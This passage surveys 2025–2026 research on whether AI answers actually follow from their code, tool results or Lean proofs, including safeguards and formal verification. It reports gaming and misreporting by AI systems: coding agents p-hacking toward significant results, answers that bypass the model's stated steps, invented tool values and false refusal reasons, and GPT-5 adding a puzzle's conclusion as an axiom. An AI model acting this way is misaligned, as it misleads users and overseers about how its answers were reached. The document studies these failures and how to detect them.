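Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied the problem in data analysis, where ordinary statistical code computes every result. They gave each AI agent a short statement of belief and one of four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Agents with opposing beliefs received the same data and the same instruction to analyze it rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

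Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap between their results then grew as they explored different analyses, and grew again when they chose which one to report. On the immigration question, it reached 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare.

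The results depended partly on how the agents measured immigration. Counting the immigrants living in a country tended to give negative effects, while counting arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with favorable views of immigration were more likely to count arrivals, though either measure is defensible. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40 reports, a majority of human reviewers passed 78%, though the reviewers often disagreed with one another. The reported number follows from the reported code, but a reader can't tell why the agent chose that code over the other 99 analyses.

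### Hiding the biasing material

Material that the step writer can't see can't bias its choice of steps. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the times, places and other values in two kinds of scheduling problem with placeholders such as `T1`, and supplied the values only when the program ran. The share of attempts in which the model solved part of the problem in its private working fell from 94% to 15%, and the amount of text spent on such solving fell by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced the solving by only about a quarter. The warning nearly eliminated programs that printed a ready-made answer, but some programs still followed an order worked out beforehand.

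In the coat example, the program would receive the purchase date and sale status only when it ran. The model could still omit the rule about sale items by mistake, but it couldn't leave the rule out to get a particular answer for this coat. Values are harder to hide when they determine which steps make sense. A user's opinion is usually easier to remove, and Christian and Mazor did this by giving a second copy of the model a redacted case.

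Researchers who study people often preregister, which means publishing a plan before collecting data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains why this doesn't easily carry over to research that uses language models. A researcher can try many configurations on an available model, choose the one that gives the desired result and only then register it. The remedy in the title is to register the plan for the next model, since nobody has been able to try configurations on it yet.

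### Comparing several plans

Another safeguard is to have several plans written independently and compare their answers. In the coat example, a vote helps only if most plans include the sale rule. If seven out of ten omit it, the majority answer will be wrong. Pooling the facts selected by all the plans would work better here, because only one plan would need to include the rule.

Miao and colleagues use many plans to judge how unusual a reported result is. They had agents with favorable, unfavorable and neutral views generate over 6,000 analyses of the immigration question, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. For a reported result t₀, they define

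m = 2 · min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from this collection. If only 1% of the analyses give a result as high as the reported one, m is 0.02. Among the results that human teams had reported for the same question, 13.5% had an m below 0.05, where random choice would put about 5%.

A low m doesn't prove that someone picked the analysis for its result, because an expert may have found a better method than most agents would try. The collection also depends on the models and beliefs used to generate it, and a single model can make the same oversight in all its plans. But the comparison costs only about $100 for the whole question, and it shows readers how the chosen analysis compares with the alternatives, which the final report leaves out.

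### Running the plan, or the planner, again

Running a program on altered inputs can expose a constant or a spurious program, but it may miss a one-sided selection. If the program for the coat considers only the purchase date, changing 10 days to 40 correctly turns "refund" into "no refund", so the program looks sound. To find the fault, the tester has to know which omitted fact to change, in this case whether the coat was a sale item, and notice that the answer stays the same.

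Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, rerun the agent that chose the plan. They first gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result 54% to 98% of the time, whereas a test fixed in advance would give one about 5% of the time. The wording of the request encouraged the agents to search for a significant result, so a neutral question might produce lower rates.

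Their correction uses the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there is no real effect. They run the agent again on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis | the analysis looks favorable) / P(agent chooses the analysis)

Here an analysis is "favorable" if its p-value is at least as low as the reported one, p. If there is no real effect, an analysis fixed in advance is favorable with probability p. By Bayes's rule, this probability becomes λp given that the agent chose the analysis, so λp is the corrected p-value. If an agent is three times as likely to choose an analysis when it looks favorable as it is overall, λ is 3, and a reported p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

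This test doesn't rely on the agent's account of its choice. In one application, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. But the test needs many runs and an agent whose habits are stable. It also detects only choices that depend on the results. An agent that always prefers one measure of immigration, whatever the results, would have a λ of 1.

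### Looking for what is missing

One could also ask a reviewer to find omissions, but language models are poor at this when the request is open-ended. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave model judges transcripts of medical consultations with pairs of notes, one containing a planted error. Across eight ways of prompting, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would achieve 50%.

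A model performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes, while another detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. According to Fox and colleagues, doctors in another study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may be better at finding omissions.

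A system that selects facts from a supplied context already has the list, so the reviewer can check whether adding each unselected fact would change the answer. In the coat example, adding fact 4 alone doesn't change the answer, and neither does adding fact 2 alone, unless someone knows that the coat was a sale item. A reviewer who checks one fact at a time could therefore miss that the two together overturn the refund. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 unselected facts have more than a million combinations.

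Telling the original model to look for opposing evidence has mixed effects. In the number experiment, prompting models to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. When Xiao and Yu told models to search for evidence against their leading answer, Qwen3-Next became 23 points more accurate, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened the counter-evidence more often.

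### The need for judgment

One objection to all these safeguards is that no fixed procedure can choose steps well. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the whole analysis in advance would prevent biased selection but remove much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. Some of the decisions that Amonkar and colleagues found written into programs were necessary, because the formal planning language couldn't express a numerical constraint and the model had to work out its consequences first. People and models also disagree about which omissions matter. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details without a written standard, the models agreed barely more than they would by chance.

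The objection is weaker when the relevant facts and rules are few and complete. A solver can take all four facts about the coat and a rule that includes the exception, so nobody has to select anything. The objection is much stronger for a research question with thousands of defensible analyses, where even trying them all requires judgment about which ones are defensible.

A system could require the model to give a reason for each choice, such as why it measured immigration by arrivals. But as with a chain of thought, the stated reason may not be the real one. A log of the analyses that the model ran and rejected is better evidence, because the software can record it without relying on the model's explanation. The log still can't include analyses that the model considered but never ran.

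## Whether the final answer follows the tool's result

PAL and similar systems run the model's steps in an interpreter and give the user the interpreter's output unchanged. In most tool use today, the software instead adds the output to the model's context, which still contains the question and the model's earlier reasoning, and the model then writes the answer.

As the bakery example showed, a model that writes the final answer after reading the tool's result can correct a wrong result or make a right one wrong. Only returning the result directly guarantees that the answer follows it. When the model writes the answer, one has to measure how often it follows the result.

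### Editing the steps

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether models change their answers when somebody changes their written steps. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule gives the answer once the steps are complete:

| Task | Steps the model writes | Rule for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | A checklist of items marked true or false | Count the items marked true |
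| Checking claims (AVeriTeC) | Yes-or-no answers to subquestions | The answers determine the verdict |
| Checking statements about tables (TabFact) | A query | Run the query |
| Predicting a Python function's output (CRUXEval) | The variables' values at each line | Work out the output from those values |

The researchers tested 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model first wrote its steps and an answer. They then put an edited version of the steps at the start of the model's reply, left the question unchanged, and had the model write only the answer. The edit introduced an error if the original steps were correct and fixed them if they were wrong.

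In one chemistry example, a model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of them to false, and the model gave a grade of 6, as the rule requires.

Write C for the rule, z and a for the original steps and answer, and z* and a* for the edited steps and the new answer. The two main measures are

F_before = share of cases where a = C(z)

F_both = share of cases where a = C(z) and a* = C(z*)

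The gap between them is meant to show how often an answer agrees with the steps only until somebody edits them. Averaging the main table's values over all 12 models gives:

| Task | Agreed before the edit | Agreed after the edit | Agreed both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| Claims | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| Tables | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
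| Code tracing | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks, which matches the table if you leave out the largest model.

The gap probably overstates how often models ignored an edit. A model that applied the rule correctly 60% of the time, at random, would agree both before and after the edit in 36% of cases, leaving a gap of 24 points even if it never ignored an edit. In chemistry grading, the models followed edited checklists almost as often as their own, so much of that gap may come from miscounting. On tables, their answers agreed with the query more often after the edit than before. Agreement clearly dropped only in checking claims and tracing code.

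### Models that bypass the trace

Code tracing offers the best evidence that models can answer without using their written steps. Suppose a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace contains `y = 4` and the output is 8. If someone changes the trace to `y = 7`, the output should be 14, but a model that works directly from the function will still write 8.

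Among the Qwen 3 models, the larger ones agreed with their own traces more often but mostly followed edited traces less often:

| Qwen 3 model | Agreed before the edit | Agreed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 26% | 26% |
| 8 billion | 55% | 35% |
| 32 billion | 66% | 27% |
| 235 billion | 74% | 17% |

The drop from 74% to 17% probably happened because the larger models worked out the output from the code themselves. Difficulty with the calculation can't easily explain it, since the edit leaves the calculation much the same. Before the edit, the largest model's answers looked the most faithful because its trace and its own calculation usually led to the same output.

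Across the tasks, models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This may be partly because a model that had written wrong steps after misreading the question could misread it again after the steps were corrected.

### Letting a tool apply the rule

In another version of the experiment, the model had to pass its steps to a tool that applied the rule, and the researchers used the tool's output as the answer. For chemistry grading, for example, the model sent a list of true and false values and the tool counted the true ones. The researchers then edited the steps as before and checked whether the model sent the edited version to the tool.

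With the tool, the gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of eight models and four tasks. The main exceptions were Gemma-2 2B (0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18) on chemistry grading. Both are small models that had trouble writing a correct tool call.

The size of the improvement is less certain because the paper gives two sets of starting gaps for checking claims. Its discussion of this experiment gives 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but its main table gives 0.41 and 0.17. All starting figures quoted here come from the main table.

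Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because models had difficulty applying the rule, but that the larger models had actively bypassed the code traces. The tool experiment alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a tool would remove both problems. It mostly shows that models can copy edited steps into a tool call.

When answers followed the steps more closely, average accuracy fell on three of the four tasks, most sharply on tables, from 49% to 28%. Without the tool, only 29% of the models' answers on the table task had agreed with their own queries, so many of the correct answers must have come from something other than the queries.

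The researchers also tried to make models follow edited steps without a tool. One prompt warned that the steps might have been altered and told the model to give them priority. A stronger version called the steps "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The researchers also fine-tuned two models on pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer followed the edited steps and the other kept to the original conclusion. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the steps both times:

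| Task | Qwen-3 8B, standard prompt | Strongest prompt | Fine-tuned | Llama-3.1 8B, standard prompt | Strongest prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 52% | 63% | 73% | 27% | 17% | 29% |
| Claims | 31% | 21% | 29% | 26% | 35% | 29% |
| Tables | 19% | 19% | 26% | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Code tracing | 30% | 30% | 37% | 22% | 25% | 34% |

Instructions worked better for some larger models on claims. Qwen-3 32B rose from 50% to 76%, and Llama-3.1 70B from 59% to 75%. The largest Qwen model fell from 10% to 1%, but its accuracy also fell to 0% on a task with two possible verdicts, which suggests the software couldn't read its answers.

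Fine-tuning raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on claims from 63% to 92% but did not make it follow edits more often. A model can therefore learn to give more accurate answers that agree with its own steps while still relying on the question.

### Correct results that models reject

These experiments edited steps that the model had written itself. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied math models trained with reinforcement learning to write and run code while they reason. They looked at what happens when the interpreter returns a correct result and the model disagrees with it.

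In one problem, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The interpreter returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had worked out in its own reasoning.

The researchers used a language model to judge more than 32,000 solutions. In between 40% and 60% of the wrong ones, the tested model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning. In every combination of four models and four sets of problems, the model had ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of the errors.

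If a model solves 55% of its problems, 15% of its errors would be about 7% of all its answers. Those answers would have been correct if the tool's result had been returned directly as the final answer.

Xu and colleagues suggest using the model's confidence in its code to decide whether it should accept the result. For a block of n tokens (words or parts of words), the confidence is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

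where pᵢ is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position i. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system tells the model to accept the output and answer. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, but the model still writes the answer and can ignore the instruction.

A model may also check a tool's result unnecessarily before accepting it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* that DeepSeek-R1 often recalculated the interpreter's results by hand, which they call "code result distrust". They were mainly concerned about the wasted effort and don't report how often this happened or changed an answer.

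To prepare training examples, they interrupted the model's reasoning at these points with the hint "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". They still wanted the model to check the logic of its code. For the bakery program, this would mean accepting that 200 − 93 − 39 − 6 is 62 but checking whether the 6 should be subtracted.

### Wrong results that models accept

Models also make the opposite mistake of relying on false tool results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from a web search, a code executor, and a second language model that summarized documents. The code executor's task was a single calculation, and the researchers changed its output by between 1% and 100%, sometimes also reversing its sign. A 10% error, for example, would turn 144 into 158.4.

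| Tool | Adopted the false result | Adopted it when the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adoption rates varied widely between models. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, adopted only 4.9% of the false calculations. The four GPT models in the test solved 85% to 94% of the problems without a tool, yet adopted the false result on about 50% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

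Six models adopted 40.2% of the false calculations when they came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied them. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the source of the calculations may not explain the whole difference.

Two Qwen models apparently often detected a problem with the false calculations they adopted. In those runs, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. But across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result from web search or the code executor included a warning to the user.

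Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the rate at which they adopted false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. The tests used falsified results, so they don't show how often such errors occur in normal use, where interpreters rarely get arithmetic wrong.

Whether a model checks a false result can also depend on the content of that result. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, with notes from a program that analyzes code without running it. Some notes falsely reported that a safety check was present. For example, one listed line 12 as checking a number before the function used it, but line 12 only ended the function and returned −1. Other notes falsely reported that an existing check was missing.

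Deepseek-chat detected 75% of flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%. The alarm seems to have made the model look for the supposedly missing check and find it, while an assurance gives a model less reason to look.

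Instructions to be more careful did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate call and showing the model which claims had failed worked better. On new functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

### Values that the tool never returned

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model responds when a tool returns nothing usable. The requests were for facts that only a tool could supply, such as a fictional account balance. The tool might return `#Zx!!` in place of the balance. The model could then report the problem, present `#Zx!!` as the balance, invent an amount such as $4,182.30, or refuse for a false reason, such as claiming that it had no access to account balances.

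In the main experiment, the researchers prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the value the tool returned. They counted an answer as misleading if it presented an unsupported value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Misleading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Redacted value | OK | 45.3% |
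| Unreadable value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

These rates count answers that repeat unusable text as well as answers that invent a value, so 45.3% is not the rate at which the model invented values. A system that returned the tool's output directly would also repeat `#Zx!!` or `[REDACTED]`, but it could not invent a value such as $4,182.30. A larger Gemini model assigned the labels, and a person checked only 30 of them.

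The overall rate was 14.10%, but it fell to 0.87% when the prompt required the model to state, on a line before its answer, whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Sethi and colleagues think this worked because it gave the model an explicit alternative to answering. Their results also suggest using ordinary software to detect unusable data and report an error before the model sees the data, though they did not test this.

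### When overriding a result helps

Whether a system gains from letting the model override results depends on how often those results are wrong. Suppose a share e of the results is wrong, either because the tool failed or because the program misrepresented the question. The model replaces a share c of the wrong results with the right answer and a share f of the right results with a wrong one. Its accuracy is then

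(1 − e)(1 − f) + ec

compared with 1 − e for direct return. Overriding improves accuracy if ec is larger than (1 − e)f.

Suppose a model that can override its tool's results corrects 60% of the wrong ones but replaces 4% of the right ones with wrong answers. If 20% of the results are wrong, overriding raises accuracy from 80% to 88.8%. If only 5% are wrong, it lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.2%. As a system's programs and tools become more accurate, the model has to reject a smaller share of right results for overriding to help.

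Even when overriding improves accuracy, the answers it changes no longer follow from the executed steps. One apparent solution is to let the model reject a result but require it to write and run a new program. The final answer then always comes from a program. But if the model makes fresh attempts until it accepts one, the probability of an answer becomes

P(a | q) ∝ g(q, a) · Σ_z P(z | q) · 1[a = E(z)]

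where g(q, a) is the probability that the model accepts a as an answer to q. The question now also affects the answer through g. A model convinced that the bakery has 62 loaves left could reject every program that returns 74 until it wrote one with the wrong sign.

The final program would show how to get 62 but not that the model had rejected 74. A log of all the runs would show the rejection. If the model writes the answer itself, the software can also display the tool's result beside it, so the user sees any difference even if the model doesn't mention it.

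### Better answers with weaker justifications

An answer can follow a correct tool result and still come with a poor explanation. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) compared seven commercial models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition math problems. They chose problems where code helps but isn't enough for a complete solution.

To find the smallest possible value of something, for instance, a model with an interpreter might try many numbers and report the smallest value it found. The answer may be right, but the search doesn't rule out a smaller value from an untried number.

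The averages for all seven models were:

| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reference solution's steps that were missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Share of comparisons in which a model judge preferred the solution | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Correctness score for individual steps | 76.7 | 71.1 |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest gain in accuracy, at 19.3 percentage points. Most differences in justification quality were modest. Two models went against the average in the direct comparisons, where the judge slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with code (50.9%) and clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's (58.6%).

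The researchers assessed the justifications only for correct answers. Models with code solved more problems, perhaps including harder ones, which could explain part of the difference in missing steps and step scores. But solutions with code also had fewer arithmetic mistakes and more errors of logic or unsupported assumptions. The judge's preference for solutions without code generally grew as the models made more tool calls.

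Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 correctly answered solutions that their measures had flagged as suspicious. They found that the model had used computation in place of necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them. A numerical search was explicit in some solutions, but stronger models such as GPT-5 tended to use the code's output with no indication that it had replaced a derivation.

Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints improved its justifications, and the judge preferred the resulting solutions to its usual solutions with code in 52.7% of comparisons. But its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it achieved without code. Fine-tuning it on pairs of better and worse justifications instead raised accuracy slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%, and the judge preferred the new solutions in 58.2% of comparisons. Their individual steps still scored lower than those GPT-4.1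 wrote without code.

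## Machine-checked proofs

In Lean, the user states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. For example, a numerical search for the smallest value doesn't count as a proof that no smaller one exists.

### A theorem and its proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, discuss a theorem that makes a good first example: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. One way to write and prove it in Lean is:

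```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factored : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The statement is everything before the first `:= by`. It introduces a real number x, assumes that x is at least −1 (`h`), and then states the claim. The rest is the proof, which factors the polynomial into (x − 1)²(x + 1) and substitutes the factored form into the claim. The last line uses the fact that the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. Here (x − 1)² is nonnegative because it is a square, and x + 1 is nonnegative because of `h`.

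`ring` and `linarith` are tactics, small programs that search for part of the proof. Nobody has to trust them, because each one produces a more detailed proof for the kernel to check. If someone changes the factorization to (x − 1)(x + 1)², `ring` finds no proof and Lean reports an error, because the two sides are different (at x = 0 they are 1 and −1).

Mathlib needs only three general axioms, but a user can add more. Lean also accepts an unfinished proof, with a warning, if it contains the placeholder `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on and shows any use of `sorry`. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 added a puzzle's conclusion as an axiom, which this command would reveal.

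Write S for the statement, π for the proof, K for the kernel and A for the permitted axioms. Then

K accepts (S, π) ⇒ S follows from A

This assumes that the kernel has no bugs, and S is true only if the axioms are. The kernel and the axioms are small enough for people to examine closely, and independent checkers can recheck the proof.

### Why the author's reasons don't matter

The formula is not about the model or its private reasoning, so the theorem would still hold if the model had guessed the factorization, copied it, or written the proof only to please a user. Something other than the proof may have convinced the model, but a reader doesn't need to know what it was.

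An interpreter guarantees less than Lean does, since it will run a bakery program that prints 74 without calculating it. The nearest equivalent in Lean is a proof that assumes its own conclusion, and that assumption appears in the list of axioms the proof uses.

A one-sided choice of facts is also less of a problem in a mathematical proof. A conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more, so new information can't overturn the proof the way it overturned the refund for the coat.

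A Lean proof that passes the checker is valid even if the system made a million attempts to find it, whereas repeated attempts can bias the answer when the steps are a program. This helps make a checked proof the strongest form of an answer certified by its steps, as long as the statement being proved stays the same. A model that is allowed to revise the statement can end up with a valid proof of something else.

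### How systems search for proofs

The kernel accepts or rejects proofs without a human judge, so developers can use its result as a reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. A neural network proposes tactics, Lean runs them and returns whatever remains to be proved, and a search procedure chooses where to continue. In the example above, the goal 0 ≤ (x − 1)²(x + 1) remains after the factorization. When nothing remains, the proof is complete, and training makes the system more likely to choose similar tactics in future.

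The reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof. Because Lean checks every step, an invalid proof can't be rewarded by luck, as a program can when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

In 2024, AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). People had translated the problems into formal language, so the systems couldn't make a problem easier by misstating it. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of six, but it wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former medalists graded them.

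Some newer work combines the two approaches. A model first finds an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and a model then writes it in Lean. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in both prose and Lean. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, is whether a smooth flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it, which took another 17 hours.

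Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three more results that OpenAI announced on October 26. OpenAI released the model's output for two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces, "exists" in a precise mathematical sense. Outsiders can't check this 1,147-page proof by any method, because OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

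### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

The title of that article gives the number as 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting some proofs and clarifying some hypotheses. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's account, which credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.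 Infobae's article, from late November, adds that OpenAI corrected other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions.

Outside mathematicians have mostly judged samples so far. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, and worries most about the proofs that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. He said that acceptance would take time.

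That count shows the limits of formalization as well as its benefits. If the formal statement is right, readers of a Lean proof don't have to check whether the theorem is true. Someone still has to decide whether it is new and whether it matters, and Buzzard considered most of the thirty irrelevant before the question of proof came up.

### Theorems that state the wrong thing

As with the logic puzzles, the kernel can't tell whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, which they state as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. They give three Lean versions, all well formed:

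| Version | Conditions on the set K | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compact and nonempty | ∃x ∈ K, ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | The intended theorem |
| B | Compact | ∃x ∈ K, ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | False |
| C | Compact and nonempty | ∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | True but trivial |

Version B fails for the empty set, which is compact but contains no point where the function could reach a maximum. The English sentence also omits "nonempty", so translating it word for word gives B. A mathematician assumes the condition without thinking about it, but a faithful translator has to add it here.

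Version C swaps "there is" and "for every", so x may now depend on y. Choosing x = y proves the statement immediately, and the statement is no longer about a maximum.

Trying to prove B would eventually expose it, because it has no valid proof. Someone who used B as a lemma, with `sorry` in place of the proof, could apply it to the empty set and derive a contradiction. C, however, would pass every check that Lean can make. Requiring a proof therefore removes many false translations but keeps the trivial ones.

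In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of a leading translator's formalizations changed the meaning. The main errors included swapped quantifiers and missing conditions. The paper warrants some caution because its abstract and results table give different figures for how many bad translations a simple check for well-formed code detects.

One of Mohammad and Sheikh's own examples also seems wrong. It translates the statement that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. (The kernel here is the set of elements that the map sends to the identity, not Lean's kernel.) The translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. They treat this as a difference in convention that doesn't affect what one can prove, but the theorem is false for monoids. Adding two natural numbers sends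 only the pair (0, 0) to 0, so the kernel is trivial, yet (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1. Researchers who study such errors can apparently overlook one, so a busy reader of Lean code can too.

*Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues' study of university textbooks, gives better evidence on how often formal statements are unfaithful to the originals. Their full system, GPT-5.2 with tools for drafting, searching and testing code in Lean, produced formal statements that compiled for 87.2% of the 227 textbook statements. Their two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful.

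Three human reviewers then examined all 67 rejected statements, and a majority found real errors in 54 of them. An expert checked 70 accepted statements and found 67 faithful. If the same share holds for all 131 accepted statements, about 60 (30%) of the 198 that compiled were wrong. The system only had to translate the statements, not prove them, so the wrong ones probably include some that, like version B, nobody could have proved. The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, appear to do much better on the same material.

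Some false theorems come from errors made before translation. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of the 227 original statements because they were false in the textbook or had lost necessary context when the researchers extracted them.

### Who wrote the statement

How much a reader has to check depends largely on who wrote the formal statement. If people write it and a machine only supplies the proof, the reader needs to examine the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms. Bastounis and colleagues mention an Anthropic formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that takes 13 million lines of Lean. A reader can understand what was proved without reading those lines, because the theorem's statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

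The Navier–Stokes problem needs a longer statement, with definitions of smoothness, pressure and many other terms. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* provides Lean versions of the four official statements, and proving any one of them would settle the prize problem. Public statements like these help because many people can inspect them and a prover can't change them unnoticed.

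Even a correct statement may be narrower than a headline suggests. OpenAI claims to have proved official statements C and D, in which the flow breaks down. Both allow an outside force to act on the fluid. The fluid in OpenAI's solution starts at rest and would stay at rest if nothing pushed it, so the breakdown must involve such a force. The result doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without one.

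The reader has much more to check when a machine translates both the statements and the proofs. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a Lean library with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who found problems in it. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of one book's target statements as formalized, but the user who checked the book couldn't find one without a fatal error. For another book, the results that the system had proved were the ones already in Mathlib. These findings come from comments in a discussion, not a systematic audit of all 26 books. But Meta's own checks of whether the translations were faithful, done mainly with other models, had missed these problems.

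### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI published its solution as a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, which appeared online on October 6, Bastounis and colleagues show that the two don't match. They argue that the Lean proof therefore doesn't show the paper's argument is correct, but they make no claim about whether it is.

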